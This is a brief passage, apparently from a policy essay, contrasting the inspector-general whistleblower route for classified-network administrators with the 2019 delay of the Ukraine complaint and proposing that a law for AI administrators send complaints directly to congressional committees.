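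An administrator on a classified network cannot lawfully take her evidence to a newspaper. She can report an urgent concern to an inspector general, who passes it to the agency's head, who is supposed to send it to Congress within seven days. For several weeks in 2019, the acting director of national intelligence withheld from Congress a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. A law for AI administrators could route complaints directly to the relevant congressional committees, with a copy to the agency's head.
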